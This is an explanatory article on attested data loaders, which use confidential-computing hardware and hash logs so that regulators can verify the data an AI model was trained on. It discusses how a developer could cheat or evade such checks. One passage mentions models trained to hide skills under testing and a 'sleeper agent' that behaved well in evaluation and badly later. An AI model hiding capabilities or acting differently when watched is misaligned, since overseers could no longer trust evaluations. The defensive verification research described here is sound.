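# Attested data loaders: using confidential-computing hardware to prove what data an AI model was trained on

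## What an attested data loader is meant to prove

An attested data loader is a proposed tool for showing an outsider what data went into an AI model. An ordinary data loader is software that reads training data from storage and passes it to the chips that do the training. The attested kind runs inside a protected part of a computer's processor, takes a short fingerprint of everything it passes on, and has the processor sign the list of fingerprints. The Developer (usually called the "Prover" in security papers) trains the model. The Verifier, who might be a regulator, a treaty body or a rival government, checks the signed list without ever seeing the data.

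The relevant rules concern what data a model may be trained on. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) gives the example of a rule about whether a text dataset contains code for cybersecurity exploits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, mentions prohibited biological sequence data.

### From documents to weights

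A language model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the long first phase, the model learns to predict text by training on documents such as web pages, books and computer code. The Developer first cleans these documents, dropping corrupted files and putting the rest into a common format. A tokenizer program then cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each one a number. Finally, the Developer joins the tokens into sequences of equal length. The system in *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), which comes closest to an attested data loader, used sequences of 1,024 tokens.

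A corpus, such as the 800-plus-gigabyte public text collection the Pile, is often too large to fit in a computer's memory. Training software therefore leaves the corpus on disk and fetches pieces as needed, usually in random order because a fixed order can bias the model.

The data loader does this fetching. It picks the next few sequences, groups them into a batch and copies the batch to the accelerators, the chips (mostly GPUs) that do the heavy arithmetic. The accelerators run the model on the batch and compare its predictions with the actual next tokens. They use the errors to compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the error. An algorithm called the optimizer then adjusts the weights, and the loader sends the next batch.

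This makes the loader a convenient place to keep a record. Suppose a Developer trains on a trillion tokens in about 950,000 batches, each with 1,024 sequences of 1,024 tokens. A list with a 32-byte fingerprint for each batch takes up about 30 megabytes, compared with several terabytes for the corpus.

The loader reads tokens, so a Verifier who wants to check the original documents needs a second signed record of how they were cleaned and tokenized. The loader's record also doesn't cover what the accelerators do with a batch after it arrives.

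### Hashes, protected hardware and signatures

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string computed from a file of any length (32 bytes for SHA-256, a common choice). Changing one comma in the file changes the hash completely, and nobody knows a feasible way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A Developer who hands over a file's hash has therefore committed to that file without showing it. The batch log is the tamper-evident record of the hashes of everything a training job read.

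A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the protected part of the processor. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes it as an isolated environment that keeps code and data confidential and intact even when an attacker controls the operating system or the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines on a server. Older TEEs, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single program in an "enclave". Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA's H100 and later GPUs can act as an additional TEE attached to such a machine.

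A measurement is a hash of what is loaded into the TEE, computed by the hardware or by software that the hardware has already measured. If the Developer changes one line of the loader, the measurement changes.

In attestation, the hardware signs its measurements so that a remote party can check them. The signed report is called a quote, and the secret key that signs it is the attestation key. The chip maker issues a certificate for this key. The Verifier can stop the Developer from replaying an old quote by sending a fresh random number that the quote must include. A program inside the TEE can also put a small value of its own into the quote. An attested data loader would put the hash of its batch log there, so one signature would cover both the loader's identity and the log's contents.

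### The claim as a chain of premises

The inference to test is that if the signed log lists only permitted data, the model learned only from permitted data. It requires six premises.

1. **The quote is genuine.** A real TEE produced it, with a key that nobody has stolen.
2. **The loader is the agreed program.** The measurement matches the code that the Developer and the Verifier both accepted.
3. **The log covers the bytes read.** Every batch that the loader handed over appears in the log exactly as the accelerators received it.
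4. **Those bytes trained these weights.** The accelerators computed their updates from the logged batches, and the model that the Verifier is asking about is the result.
5. **This holds on every machine.** A large model trains on thousands of accelerators at once, and each machine that feeds them needs the same guarantees.
6. **Nothing else shaped the weights.** No other data, before, during or after the logged run, had an effect on the model. The short name for this premise is exclusivity.

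Baker and colleagues point out that a party trying to cheat a verification scheme has to defeat only one part of it, and will pick the part where detection is least likely. This also applies to attested data loaders, so the argument that a model was trained on particular data is roughly as strong as its weakest premise, however good the cryptography is elsewhere.

Unlike the other claims, exclusivity is negative, because it means that the developer used no other training data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a developer who trains on a privately scraped dataset first and then on the approved one. An accurate log of the second run would still mislead because it would omit the first. Baker and colleagues think their methods could verify a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, since a small amount of computing is enough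 to break the stricter rule.

The Verifier also has to establish that the logged data is permitted, and a hash doesn't reveal what a text contains. The Verifier can compare the logged hashes with reference values for approved datasets, which Chantasantitam and colleagues expect a trusted authority to supply, but this works only for datasets that somebody has already approved. Alternatively, the Developer can let an agreed test program read the data inside protected hardware and output only a pass or a fail. This depends on the program recognizing forbidden material, which a Developer may have disguised.

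### Why a Verifier would want the record

Examining the finished model is simpler than verifying its training data, and it is enough to answer some questions. A Verifier who wants to know whether a model can write exploit code can ask it to. If the model fails or refuses, it may never have learned the skill, or its makers may have trained it to hide the skill under test. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this an asymmetric burden of proof, because a state can show that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but no single demonstration shows that a capability is missing. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) cites an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a "sleeper agent", a model that behaved well during evaluation and badly later.

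Reading the weights directly does not settle what a model was trained on either. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, describes current methods for understanding models' inner workings as inadequate for reliably verifying those workings to other parties. Watching the data center from outside does not help much because, as Shavit notes, training a beneficial model takes the same hardware as training a harmful one, and at most the code and the data differ.

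The Verifier needs to know about the training data, but at present has only the Developer's word. *ExclaveFL* (2024) cites the EU AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to give information on their training data, including its type and provenance. Providers give this information without proof, and nobody can check it by querying the model.

Developers have strong reasons not to hand over the training corpus, which is a trade secret and may contain personal or licensed material. The stakes are higher between states. Harack and colleagues note that the Biological Weapons Convention lacks a verification protocol partly because effective inspection would have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms.

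Even if a Developer published everything, that would not prove that the published data produced the published model. Aguirre and Millet point out that the same code and data can yield different weights on each run, so a Verifier who retrains the model at great expense may still be unable to tell whether it did. The record therefore has to be made while training happens.

### Where the proposal comes from

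No paper proposes an attested data loader under that name. The term describes a design that one can assemble from published parts, the oldest of which predate governments' interest in the subject. *GOAT* (2020) is about a customer who sends a dataset for training on someone else's machines. A TEE supervises an ordinary GPU and, if it detects no violation, signs a hash of the final weights, a version number, the dataset and the customer's public key. The signed hash ties the model to the dataset but does not list which data training read at each step.

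Shavit took up the problem for arms control, proposing a design in which firmware on each chip occasionally saves a copy of the weights in its memory. The developer keeps a transcript of the training data, settings and intermediate checkpoints, and inspectors check whether the training it describes would produce the saved weights. The hardware records the weights but not the training data, so inspectors rely on the developer's transcript to know what the data was.

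By 2024 several groups were looking at TEEs instead. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests that cloud customers could use them to prove facts about their workloads to a regulator, and lists the use of a particular training dataset among the facts worth checking. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) proposes that a chip return a hash of a computation's inputs and outputs, which is most of the idea behind an attested data loader. *Laminator* (2024) is a working system in which an SGX enclave takes in a training set, a model architecture and the training settings, trains the model, and signs a "proof of training". It handles classifiers on ordinary processors and is far from handling large language models.

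Aguirre and Millet's July 2024 work is a joint project of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, and Mithril Security, a startup that builds software for secure hardware. Their prototype, AICert, uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that most servers already have. The chip records hashes of the firmware and software as the machine starts, then binds the training code and data to the resulting weights. Aguirre and Millet say this lets a Verifier confirm that the Developer used no additional data and introduced no backdoors. The claim about backdoors goes too far, because the hashes can match even when the declared data contains a backdoor. They list poisoned datasets and the lack of any outside audit as problems still to address. AICert also works only for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an existing model, and only with data that is publicly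 available online.

In 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board included the provenance of training data among the properties that verifiers could check today or in the near future. It also reported that experts disagree widely about hardware mechanisms that states could use on one another, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Baker and colleagues describe "workload certificates", signed by the Developer's own chips, which attest that a model came from specific code and data. They note that a limited version already exists as open-source software. In Harack and colleagues' scheme, protected hardware issues cryptographic commitments (in effect, hashes) to all the data and code in a computation. The Developer later reveals the real data inside a neutral data center that both sides built, where agreed programs test it. They judge that rules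 on data-center computing cannot be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort.

No published system proves everything an attested data loader is meant to prove about a large-scale pretraining run. Chantasantitam and colleagues come nearest. Their software runs in a TDX virtual machine with one H100 GPU and hashes each record when the loader samples it from disk. They pretrained GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters, in about seven hours and fine-tuned models of up to 8 billion parameters. They leave proofs of training across many machines to future work, whereas frontier developers train on thousands of accelerators for months.

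Others have moved the training itself out of the TEE. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) calls it impractical to train a large modern model on a single server, let alone inside that server's TEE, and uses the TEE only to recompute samples of the training afterwards. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, use no TEE and certify training runs for models of up to 2 billion parameters, about sixteen times the size of that GPT-2.

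### Two adversaries

Chip makers designed this hardware for a different problem. For example, a hospital might rent a server from a cloud company but not want the company's staff, or a hacker inside the company's systems, to read patient records. The hospital picks the program, checks the quote, and only then sends its data. The cloud company holds the machine, but it has little to gain from opening a server to spy on one customer, and it would risk its business by doing so.

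When a Developer proves to a Verifier what data it trained on, the Developer supplies the data and, if it runs its own data center, also owns the machines. The hardware must then prevent its owner from making it sign something false, rather than hide data the owner already has. The crucial secret is the attestation key, which sits inside a chip that the owner can pull out of its socket.

Shavit models the Developer as a "covert adversary" that may benefit from breaking the rule but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. The Developer may be a company checked by its own government or a state checked by another state. Shavit wants the scheme to withstand government hacking groups willing to attack hardware and supply chains.

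The systems that researchers have built assume a weaker opponent. Chantasantitam and colleagues require that a malicious Developer be unable to produce false attestations, even if it controls the host's software, the disk and the network. But they trust the processor and the GPU, and they put physical attacks, such as tapping the memory bus or swapping the GPU, out of scope. They are applying a threat model meant for cloud hosts to a Developer. That model may be adequate for a company that rents its machines, since the company cannot touch the hardware without the cloud provider's help. But it leaves out physical attacks, which are an obvious option for a state with its own data centers.

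The 2025 reports on international agreements cover this stronger opponent. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current implementations, partly because operators and suppliers are untrusted. Harack and colleagues add physical controls, in which both sides inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously. Under that plan, the Verifier relies on inspectors and seals as well as the signature.

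## How the processor and GPU sign a statement about what they run

Two of the six premises, that the quote is genuine and that the loader is the agreed program, depend on how the hardware builds a quote. Intel has published a detailed description of this process for TDX. The process begins when the server creates the confidential virtual machine that will run the loader.

### Measuring the virtual machine

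The TDX module, an Intel program that runs in a protected mode of the processor, hashes the initial contents of the virtual machine's memory. The resulting 48-byte SHA-384 hash, called MRTD, stays fixed for the life of the virtual machine. It usually covers only the virtual firmware, the program that starts the operating system.

The operating system and the loader arrive later, and their hashes go into four runtime registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register. It can only "extend" it, which mixes a new item into the old value. Phala, a company that hosts confidential virtual machines, gives the formula, in which ‖ joins two strings:

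RTMR_new = SHA384(RTMR_old ‖ SHA384(event))

The final value depends on every item and on their order. The Developer sends the Verifier a list of the items, called an event log, and the Verifier recomputes the chain. If the Developer leaves a measured configuration file off the list, the result will not match the register.

Software, not the hardware, determines what goes into these registers. Intel's specification for its quoting software describes a convention in which the virtual firmware fills registers 0 and 1, and the operating system and application fill 2 and 3. Each stage has to hash the next one before starting it. If a stage loads a file without hashing it, the registers have no record of that file.

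AMD's SEV-SNP has no runtime registers. A separate security processor inside the AMD chip hashes the starting memory into one "launch digest", so anything loaded later must be tied to that digest in some other way. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper on a service that runs AI features on encrypted messages, describes one way to do this. The launch digest covers the firmware, the kernel, the kernel's start-up options and a small starter file system. The starter file system contains the expected hash of the main file system and checks the main file system against it before use. The main file system contains a program that checks each application package. The 48-byte launch digest therefore commits Meta to the whole stack, provided that every stage does its check.

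### From a local report to a signed quote

When software inside a TDX machine requests a quote, it supplies 64 bytes that it chooses, called the report data. The TDX module combines them with the measurements, the configuration flags and the version numbers of its own components. The processor then adds an authentication code, a tag that only software on the same physical machine can check, so a Verifier elsewhere cannot yet use this local report.

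Next, the quoting enclave checks the tag and signs the report with the attestation key, which turns the report into a quote. The quoting enclave is a program that Intel wrote and signed, and it runs in an SGX enclave on the same server.

The Verifier needs a reason to trust that key, because the quoting enclave generated it on the Developer's own server. A second Intel enclave therefore derives another key, the provisioning certification key, from secrets inside the processor and uses it to sign a hash of the attestation key's public half. Intel publishes a certificate for each provisioning certification key, and a chain of signatures links that certificate to Intel's root certificate. A Verifier who trusts whoever controls the root can check the signatures from the root certificate down to the quote.

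AMD's chain is shorter. The security processor itself signs the report, with a key that it derives from its firmware's version numbers and a secret burned into the chip. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the chip's key in a certificate that lists the firmware versions.

That certificate is better evidence of the patch level than the report is. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a client that read the patch level from the report. An attacker who had compromised old firmware could have made the report show a newer version. Meta changed the client to read the level from AMD's certificate, which compromised firmware cannot forge.

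### The GPU's own report

TDX and SEV-SNP protect the processor and its encrypted memory. The PCIe connection between the processor and the GPU is outside that protection, so the host can tap and alter it. An H100 in confidential mode extends the protection across the connection, but the confidential virtual machine has to set up and check the GPU, so Intel describes a GPU alone as an incomplete TEE.

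NVIDIA has not published full specifications of its GPU confidential-computing system. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed how it works by instrumenting NVIDIA's open-source drivers, intercepting traffic to an H100 and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents.

The process starts with secure boot. The GPU contains several small control processors, and each piece of firmware needs a valid NVIDIA signature before it can run. If an owner writes modified firmware to the card, the card will not run it.

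Next, the NVIDIA driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret through the industry protocol SPDM. From this secret they derive separate keys for commands, data copies and error messages. The virtual machine encrypts outgoing data and places it in a buffer that the host can see, and the GPU decrypts it inside protected memory. A firewall also hides most of the GPU's control registers from the host. Gu and colleagues scanned the whole register window and found that 7.94% of fields returned values in ordinary mode, compared with 0.02% in confidential mode. That 0.02% amounts to 1,042 readable fields, and NVIDIA has not documented what all of them do.

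Gu and colleagues found that, within the session, the driver encrypts the content of its commands to the GPU's main control processor but leaves the queue's bookkeeping in plain text. A malicious host could alter the bookkeeping to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They could not determine how well the system protects the traffic of CUDA, the NVIDIA software that sends training data and programs to the GPU, because the relevant code is closed-source. They expect the system to encrypt the training data, but they infer this from what the design requires.

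The GPU can then prove its identity. NVIDIA burns a unique key into each chip at the factory, and the GPU combines that key with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key. It uses the attestation key to sign a report containing 64 measurement records and the firmware and driver versions. The report also includes a random number from whoever requested it, according to *EnclaveX* (2026).

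Software in the virtual machine usually checks the report, in three steps:

1. It follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's root, using its own copy of the root so that a corrupted driver cannot substitute another. It also asks an NVIDIA online service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them.
2. It downloads from NVIDIA a signed file of reference values for that driver and firmware version.
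3. It compares each record with the reference values. If they match, the user can mark the GPU as ready for work.

These records cover NVIDIA's firmware and the card's configuration. They do not identify the training program, which the virtual machine sends to the GPU later, so the evidence of which program the GPU ran comes from the CPU's quote.

### Tying the two reports together

The Verifier now has a signed document from each of the two manufacturers, but the documents may not describe hardware that is used together. A Developer could show a report from a correctly configured H100 while training on another card that is not in confidential mode.

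One defence is to put the GPU check inside the agreed software. Meta's virtual machine requests the GPU's report at startup, compares it with NVIDIA's reference values and shuts down if the check fails. The launch digest covers the code that does this, so a remote party who accepts the digest can infer that the GPU passed.

Another approach is to give the Verifier both reports and bind them through the CPU's report data. Secret Network, a blockchain project that offers confidential virtual machines, puts the random number from the GPU's report into this field. Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are drafting a common format for such joint results. Their draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), includes an optional entry for whether all the components are provably bound to one another, which can be "true",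 "false" or "unknown".

A shared random number shows that both reports belong to the same exchange, but not that both chips are in the same server, because a GPU elsewhere could sign the same number. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, NVIDIA's reports do not identify the virtual machine the GPU serves, and attackers have exploited this by using a report from another GPU. The link between the two chips therefore depends on the measured driver, which opened the encrypted session with the GPU it checked. If the CPU's quote is forged, the GPU's report cannot compensate for it.

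### What a random challenge prevents

The Verifier's fresh random number, called a nonce, stops the Developer from replaying an old quote. Without it, the Developer could run the agreed loader once on approved data, save the quote and present it later as evidence about a different run.

Meta's system lacked this protection when Trail of Bits audited it. An attacker who broke into one TEE once could have saved its report and connection keys, set up a fake server anywhere, and presented the same report to WhatsApp users indefinitely. Meta now includes a random value from the user's device in every report.

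A nonce shows when the quote was signed, but a long training run needs challenges throughout, or at least at its start and end. A nonce also does not stop a live relay, in which the Developer passes the challenge to another machine and returns that machine's answer. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that attestation certifies what code is running but not where. It proposes matching the quote with evidence from the server's Trusted Platform Module, so that both must come from the same physical machine.

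### Checking one quote field by field

Suppose the Developer runs the agreed loader in a TDX virtual machine with one H100, and the Verifier sends a 32-byte nonce near the end of the run. The virtual machine passes the nonce to the GPU, which returns a signed report. The virtual machine then computes a SHA-512 hash over the nonce, the hash of the batch log and the hash of the GPU's report. This hash is 64 bytes long, so it fills the report data field of the TDX quote. The Developer sends the Verifier the quote, the GPU's report, the event log and the hash of the batch log.

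The Verifier works through the following checks.

1. **Signatures.** The Verifier follows the certificates from Intel's root to the provisioning certification key, then checks that key's signature on the attestation key and the attestation key's signature on the quote. It also consults Intel's current revocation lists.
2. **Firmware level.** Intel's checking software returns one of eleven results. One means that everything is in order, three mean rejection, and seven are warnings, such as outdated firmware, that leave the decision to the Verifier. A Verifier might allow a grace period after Intel issues a patch.
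3. **TDX module.** The quote contains a hash of the module, which should match a version that Intel has released.
4. **Debug flag.** This must be zero. In debug mode the host can read the virtual machine's memory.
5. **MRTD.** The value must equal the hash of the agreed virtual firmware.
6. **Runtime registers.** The Verifier recomputes each register from the event log, then checks every item in the log against the approved list of kernels, packages, loader files and settings. An unfamiliar item is a reason to reject the quote even if the arithmetic works.
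7. **Report data.** The Verifier recomputes the SHA-512 hash from the nonce, the batch log hash and the GPU's report. A mismatch means that the Developer has substituted one of them or sent an old quote.
8. **GPU report.** The Verifier checks the nonce, the signature, the certificates and the measurements against NVIDIA's reference values, and confirms that the card is in confidential mode.

Intel's software checks the signatures and the firmware level, and leaves the rest of the quote for the Verifier to check. A Verifier who stops when the software returns "OK" knows that some virtual machine started on a genuine Intel chip, but not what that machine is running.

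If all eight checks pass, the Verifier has established that a virtual machine started from known code on a genuine chip, with known firmware and in a stated configuration, and that software inside it supplied these 64 bytes after the Verifier sent the nonce. Intel's guide makes a similarly narrow claim, that attestation lets software show it was properly started on a platform. The Verifier has to read the code to judge whether the software then behaved properly and whether the batch log is accurate.

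### When every field matches and the conclusion is still wrong

Even if the loader is exactly the agreed program, it can contain a bug. The Developer supplies the files that the loader reads, and both parties have its source code. If the loader mishandles an oversized entry in a data file, the Developer can construct a file that overwrites the loader's memory and takes control of the program. The loader could then record false hashes in the batch log and request a quote. MRTD and the runtime registers would not change, because the Developer altered the program only in memory, after it was measured.

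In *EXIA*, Huang, Kao and colleagues (2026) designed a defence against this type of attack. They observe that these attacks start with an unexpected input, so their system hashes every input before the protected program receives it. A more privileged part of the TEE does the hashing, so a hijacked program cannot alter the record. The user compares the final hash with one computed from the inputs they meant to send. Training a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 took 0.47% longer with this defence.

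The method requires the user to know all the inputs in advance, which suits a public dataset but not a secret corpus. It also assumes that the user's inputs are harmless. In a check on a Developer, the Developer chooses the inputs and might cheat, so the declared dataset could include the malicious file. A very simple loader would help more, because one that copies fixed-length blocks of numbers has far less code to attack than one that unpacks compressed documents.

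The GPU has the same gap between start-up and run time. *WarpGuard* (2026) traces the path a program takes through its instructions on the CPU and GPU, and ties each GPU launch to the point in the CPU program that requested it. It is a software prototype for embedded devices, and the paper describes this kind of attestation as underexplored.

A different failure occurs when a measured program loads something that nobody measured. Many data loaders are Python scripts. If the registers cover the Python interpreter but not the scripts, the Developer can rewrite the sampling code and every field will still match. Trail of Bits found two real examples in Meta's system:

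- The virtual machine read a file of environment settings after the measurement. An insider could have used a setting called LD_PRELOAD to make the system load malicious code, and attestation would still have succeeded.
- The measurement left out the tables that describe the available hardware to the operating system. A malicious host could have used false tables to invent a device with access to protected memory.

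Trail of Bits's audit found 28 problems, eight of them severe, and Meta fixed sixteen fully and four partly before launch. Meta now rejects dangerous settings and checks signatures on the hardware tables. Trail of Bits's rule is that a TEE must either measure each thing it loads or treat it as hostile. The rule also applies to training data, because it arrives after start-up. In a training check, the attacker could be the whole company, not just one rogue employee.

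The reference values can also be a weak point, because a hash is useful only to a Verifier who knows what produced it. If the Developer builds the loader's image and supplies the expected hash, a match shows only that the Developer ran the image it built. A reproducible build solves this, because anyone who compiles the published source code gets the same image, byte for byte. Small differences such as timestamps and file order make this hard for an entire operating system, and Trail of Bits reports that Meta has made progress on reproducible builds but has not fully achieved them.

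As a partial substitute, Meta records the hash of every released program in a log kept by another company, Cloudflare, and gives the programs to approved researchers. This makes it hard to run a secret version for one user. Researchers can examine a program but cannot confirm that it was built from the source code. Meta keeps its models private, so outsiders cannot inspect what the models' hashes stand for.

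For a training check, the Verifier could itself compile the loader's image and give it to the Developer. It cannot do the same for the GPU's firmware, because NVIDIA writes that firmware and keeps most of it closed. NVIDIA also supplies the reference values, so a match shows that the card runs firmware NVIDIA approved, but outsiders cannot establish from source code what that firmware does.

Finally, the owner could take the GPU out of confidential mode after the check. The H100 makes this difficult during a job. Gu and colleagues found that a mode change takes effect only after the card resets, and that the GPU's security processor deletes the session keys and wipes the protected memory before that memory becomes visible again. The driver in the virtual machine then loses its connection, and the job should fail.

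The Developer could still stop the job, reset the card, attach it to an ordinary virtual machine and continue training from saved weights without a log, and the earlier quote would remain valid. Kostal and colleagues state in their draft that a joint result describes the system only as it was when the evidence was collected, and that the operator must block later changes such as adding a GPU. They also assume that GPUs do not share confidential data directly, but GPUs in large training jobs normally do.

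An agreed loader could request a new GPU report at intervals, record each one in the runtime registers, and stop permanently if the session breaks. The Verifier could then account for the card's time in that virtual machine, but not for what the card did before or afterwards.

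## How the loader records the data it reads

The 64 bytes of report data in a quote link the batch log to the agreed loader. Whether the log matches the data the accelerators received depends on when and how the loader hashes that data.

Hashing the dataset file and putting the hash in the quote before training starts doesn't prove what data the loader later reads, because the Developer controls the disk. If the loader hashes an approved file at noon and reads the first batch a minute later, the Developer can replace the file in between. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

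The loader therefore has to copy each record into protected memory, hash the copy, and send that same copy to the GPU. This is easy to get wrong because most training software "maps" large datasets, which means the operating system makes the file look like ordinary memory and fetches each piece from disk when the program accesses it. The operating system can also discard a piece and fetch it again. A loader that hashes a mapped record and then rereads it for training could therefore hash one version and send another to the GPU.

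The timing of the hashing matters less when the Developer does not control the storage. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform that uses no TEE and hashes the datasets and the finished model only after training ends. Customers upload data and settings but cannot run their own code, and only the platform can write to its storage. This restricts customers to a few approved workflows for classification and regression, which would not suit a frontier developer.

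### Three ways to record a dataset

If the whole dataset fits in protected memory, the loader can copy it there, hash it once and train from the copy. When Chantasantitam and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 this way, hashing the 2.74-gigabyte dataset took 2.27 seconds of a run that lasted almost seven hours. Their virtual machine had 128 gigabytes of memory, but the 20.7-trillion-token pretraining corpus described in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a technical report on a language model, would take up at least 41 terabytes at two bytes per token.

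A Merkle tree lets the data stay on disk while the loader keeps only one hash, the root, in protected memory. To build the tree, someone hashes every record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only the root remains. To check record 5 in a dataset of eight, the loader reads the record and three hashes from disk. The hashes cover record 6, records 7 and 8, and records 1 to 4. The loader recomputes the root from these and stops if the result doesn't match the root in protected memory. The number of hashes grows slowly with the size of the dataset. If JoyAI's corpus were cut into sequences of 1,024 tokens, it would have about 20 billion records, and each check would need 35 hashes, or 1,120 bytes.

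The tree also lets the Verifier pick a record and ask the Developer to prove that it is present. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) builds each leaf from a sample's identifier, its label and the hashes of its files, so changing one label changes the root. The training program there checks the root before it loads any data. This detects earlier tampering by an outsider, but the Developer could still alter the files after the check.

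The third method is a multiset hash, a fingerprint of a collection in which items can repeat and order does not matter. *Incremental Multiset Hash Functions and Their Application to Memory Integrity Checking* (Clarke, Devadas and colleagues, 2003) introduced these functions, which a program can update with little computation when the collection grows. The loader adds each record's hash to a running total as it reads, and the Verifier compares the final total with the total for the approved dataset.

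The loader can leave the comparison until the end because the quote is the first thing the Verifier relies on. Clarke, Suh and colleagues (2005) make a similar observation in *Towards Constant Bandwidth Overhead Integrity Checking of Untrusted Data*, that many programs perform a long series of data operations before the one critical operation that exports a result. However, the loader detects a swapped record only after the record has helped to train the model. An honest Developer with a faulty disk could lose months of computing, whereas a Merkle tree would have stopped the run at the first bad record.

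| Record | Kept in protected memory | When a swapped record is caught | Short proof that one record is present | Shows the order of reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hash | The whole dataset | A swap on disk has no effect | No | No |
| Merkle tree | A 32-byte root | Before the GPU receives it | Yes | No |
| Multiset hash | A 256-byte total | At the end of the run | No | No |

### A multiset hash in small numbers

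Chantasantitam and colleagues use a version that multiplies the records' hashes together and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime number q:

MSH = h(record 1) × h(record 2) × … × h(record n) mod q

Here h turns a record into a number smaller than q. A record that the loader reads twice appears in the product twice.

Let the modulus q be 101, and let records A, B and C have the hashes 7, 12 and 30. A loader that reads A, B, C computes 7 × 12 = 84, then 84 × 30 = 2,520, which leaves a remainder of 96 when divided by 101. A loader that reads C, A, B computes 30 × 7 = 210, which leaves a remainder of 8, and then 8 × 12 = 96. Every order gives 96. If the loader reads A twice and skips C, it gets 7 × 7 × 12 = 588, which leaves a remainder of 83, so the Verifier detects the mismatch.

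Several machines can also share the work. One machine can read A and B and report 84, another can read C and report 30, and the product of the two totals is again 96. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) uses this property to combine partial totals from many workers, though the multiset hash it uses to protect large data tables adds instead of multiplying.

With numbers this small, cheating is easy. Suppose a forbidden record D has the hash 5 and a meaningless filler record E has the hash 6. Since 5 × 6 = 30, a loader that reads A, B, D and E also ends with 96. The prototype by Chantasantitam and colleagues uses a 2,048-bit prime because the method's security relies on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, which is true only for very large numbers.

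Arithmetic on such numbers is slow. *Elliptic Curve Multiset Hash* (2016) describes an alternative that uses points on an elliptic curve. Chantasantitam and colleagues tried a simple version and cut hashing time by 47%. Its running time depends on the data, which could leak information about private records, so they recommend it only for public datasets.

### Which batch came at which step

The multiset hash is the same whatever order the loader reads the records in, so it proves which records the loader read but not which batch it delivered at each step. The order can affect the model, and a Verifier who wants to recompute a training step has to know which batch it used.

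Chantasantitam and colleagues solve part of this problem by hashing each record together with its index, which is its position in the dataset. If the loader requests record 5 and the disk returns record 9, the loader hashes the contents of record 9 with the number 5, and the total is wrong. The Developer therefore cannot shuffle the file undetected. But the index does not show the step at which the loader read a record, so requesting record 5 and then record 9 gives the same total as requesting 9 and then 5.

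To prove the sequence, the loader needs a log in which each entry depends on the one before:

entry_t = SHA256(step ‖ machine ‖ batch hash ‖ entry_(t−1))

The batch hash is an ordinary hash of the batch's records, in order. The step number exposes gaps, and the machine number stops the Developer from presenting one machine's log as the logs of two. Each entry also depends on the previous one, so changing an entry changes every entry after it. The last entry goes into the signed quote. Suppose the loader delivered batch X at step 1 and batch Y at step 2. If the Developer later swapped them in the log, the last entry would no longer match the signed value.

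*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) proposes a ledger of this sort that records the step number, the identifiers of the documents in the batch, test scores and a commitment to the updated weights. An auditor can confirm that nobody has altered the ledger, but the paper states that this does not show that the training computation was correct. Liu and Sharma also keep a signed chain of records, one for each update. Each record includes the hash of the batch and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after the update.

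Another approach is to fix the order in advance. In *OVIG* (2026), a scheme for checking outsourced training, the published task determines the whole batch schedule, so the trainer and the checkers can both compute it before training starts. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) includes the sampling policy and random seeds among the facts that a developer should bind to a model. For an attested loader, this would mean measuring the shuffling code and recording its seed. The Verifier could then compute the order, and a Merkle root or a multiset total would be enough to identify the records. The Developer should not choose the seed alone, because it could try thousands of seeds and keep the order that suited it best. The Verifier could contribute a random number to prevent this.

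Long training runs crash, and the Developer restarts them from saved weights, so under both approaches the loader has to continue its log from a saved entry. A dishonest Developer could restart twice from the same entry with different data, producing two internally valid logs, and then show the Verifier whichever it preferred. If the loader sends its latest entry to the Verifier every hour, the Developer has to commit to one version before it knows how the run will turn out.

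### Results from the PAL\*M prototype

Chantasantitam and colleagues wrote their recorder in Python and ran it on a virtual machine with 32 virtual processors and the H100. They ran each experiment five times and compared it with the same job on the same protected machine without recording, so the results leave out the slowdown from confidential mode itself.

They pretrained GPT-2 on BookCorpus, a collection of unpublished novels, and fine-tuned three larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini, on about 52,000 instruction-response pairs. They also attested chat sessions, quantization (compressing a model), dataset preparation and model tests, including MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 fields. For operations that use a dataset, the table gives times with the dataset kept on disk. The last column shows the extra time as a share of the time without recording.

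| Operation | Without recording | With recording | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% |
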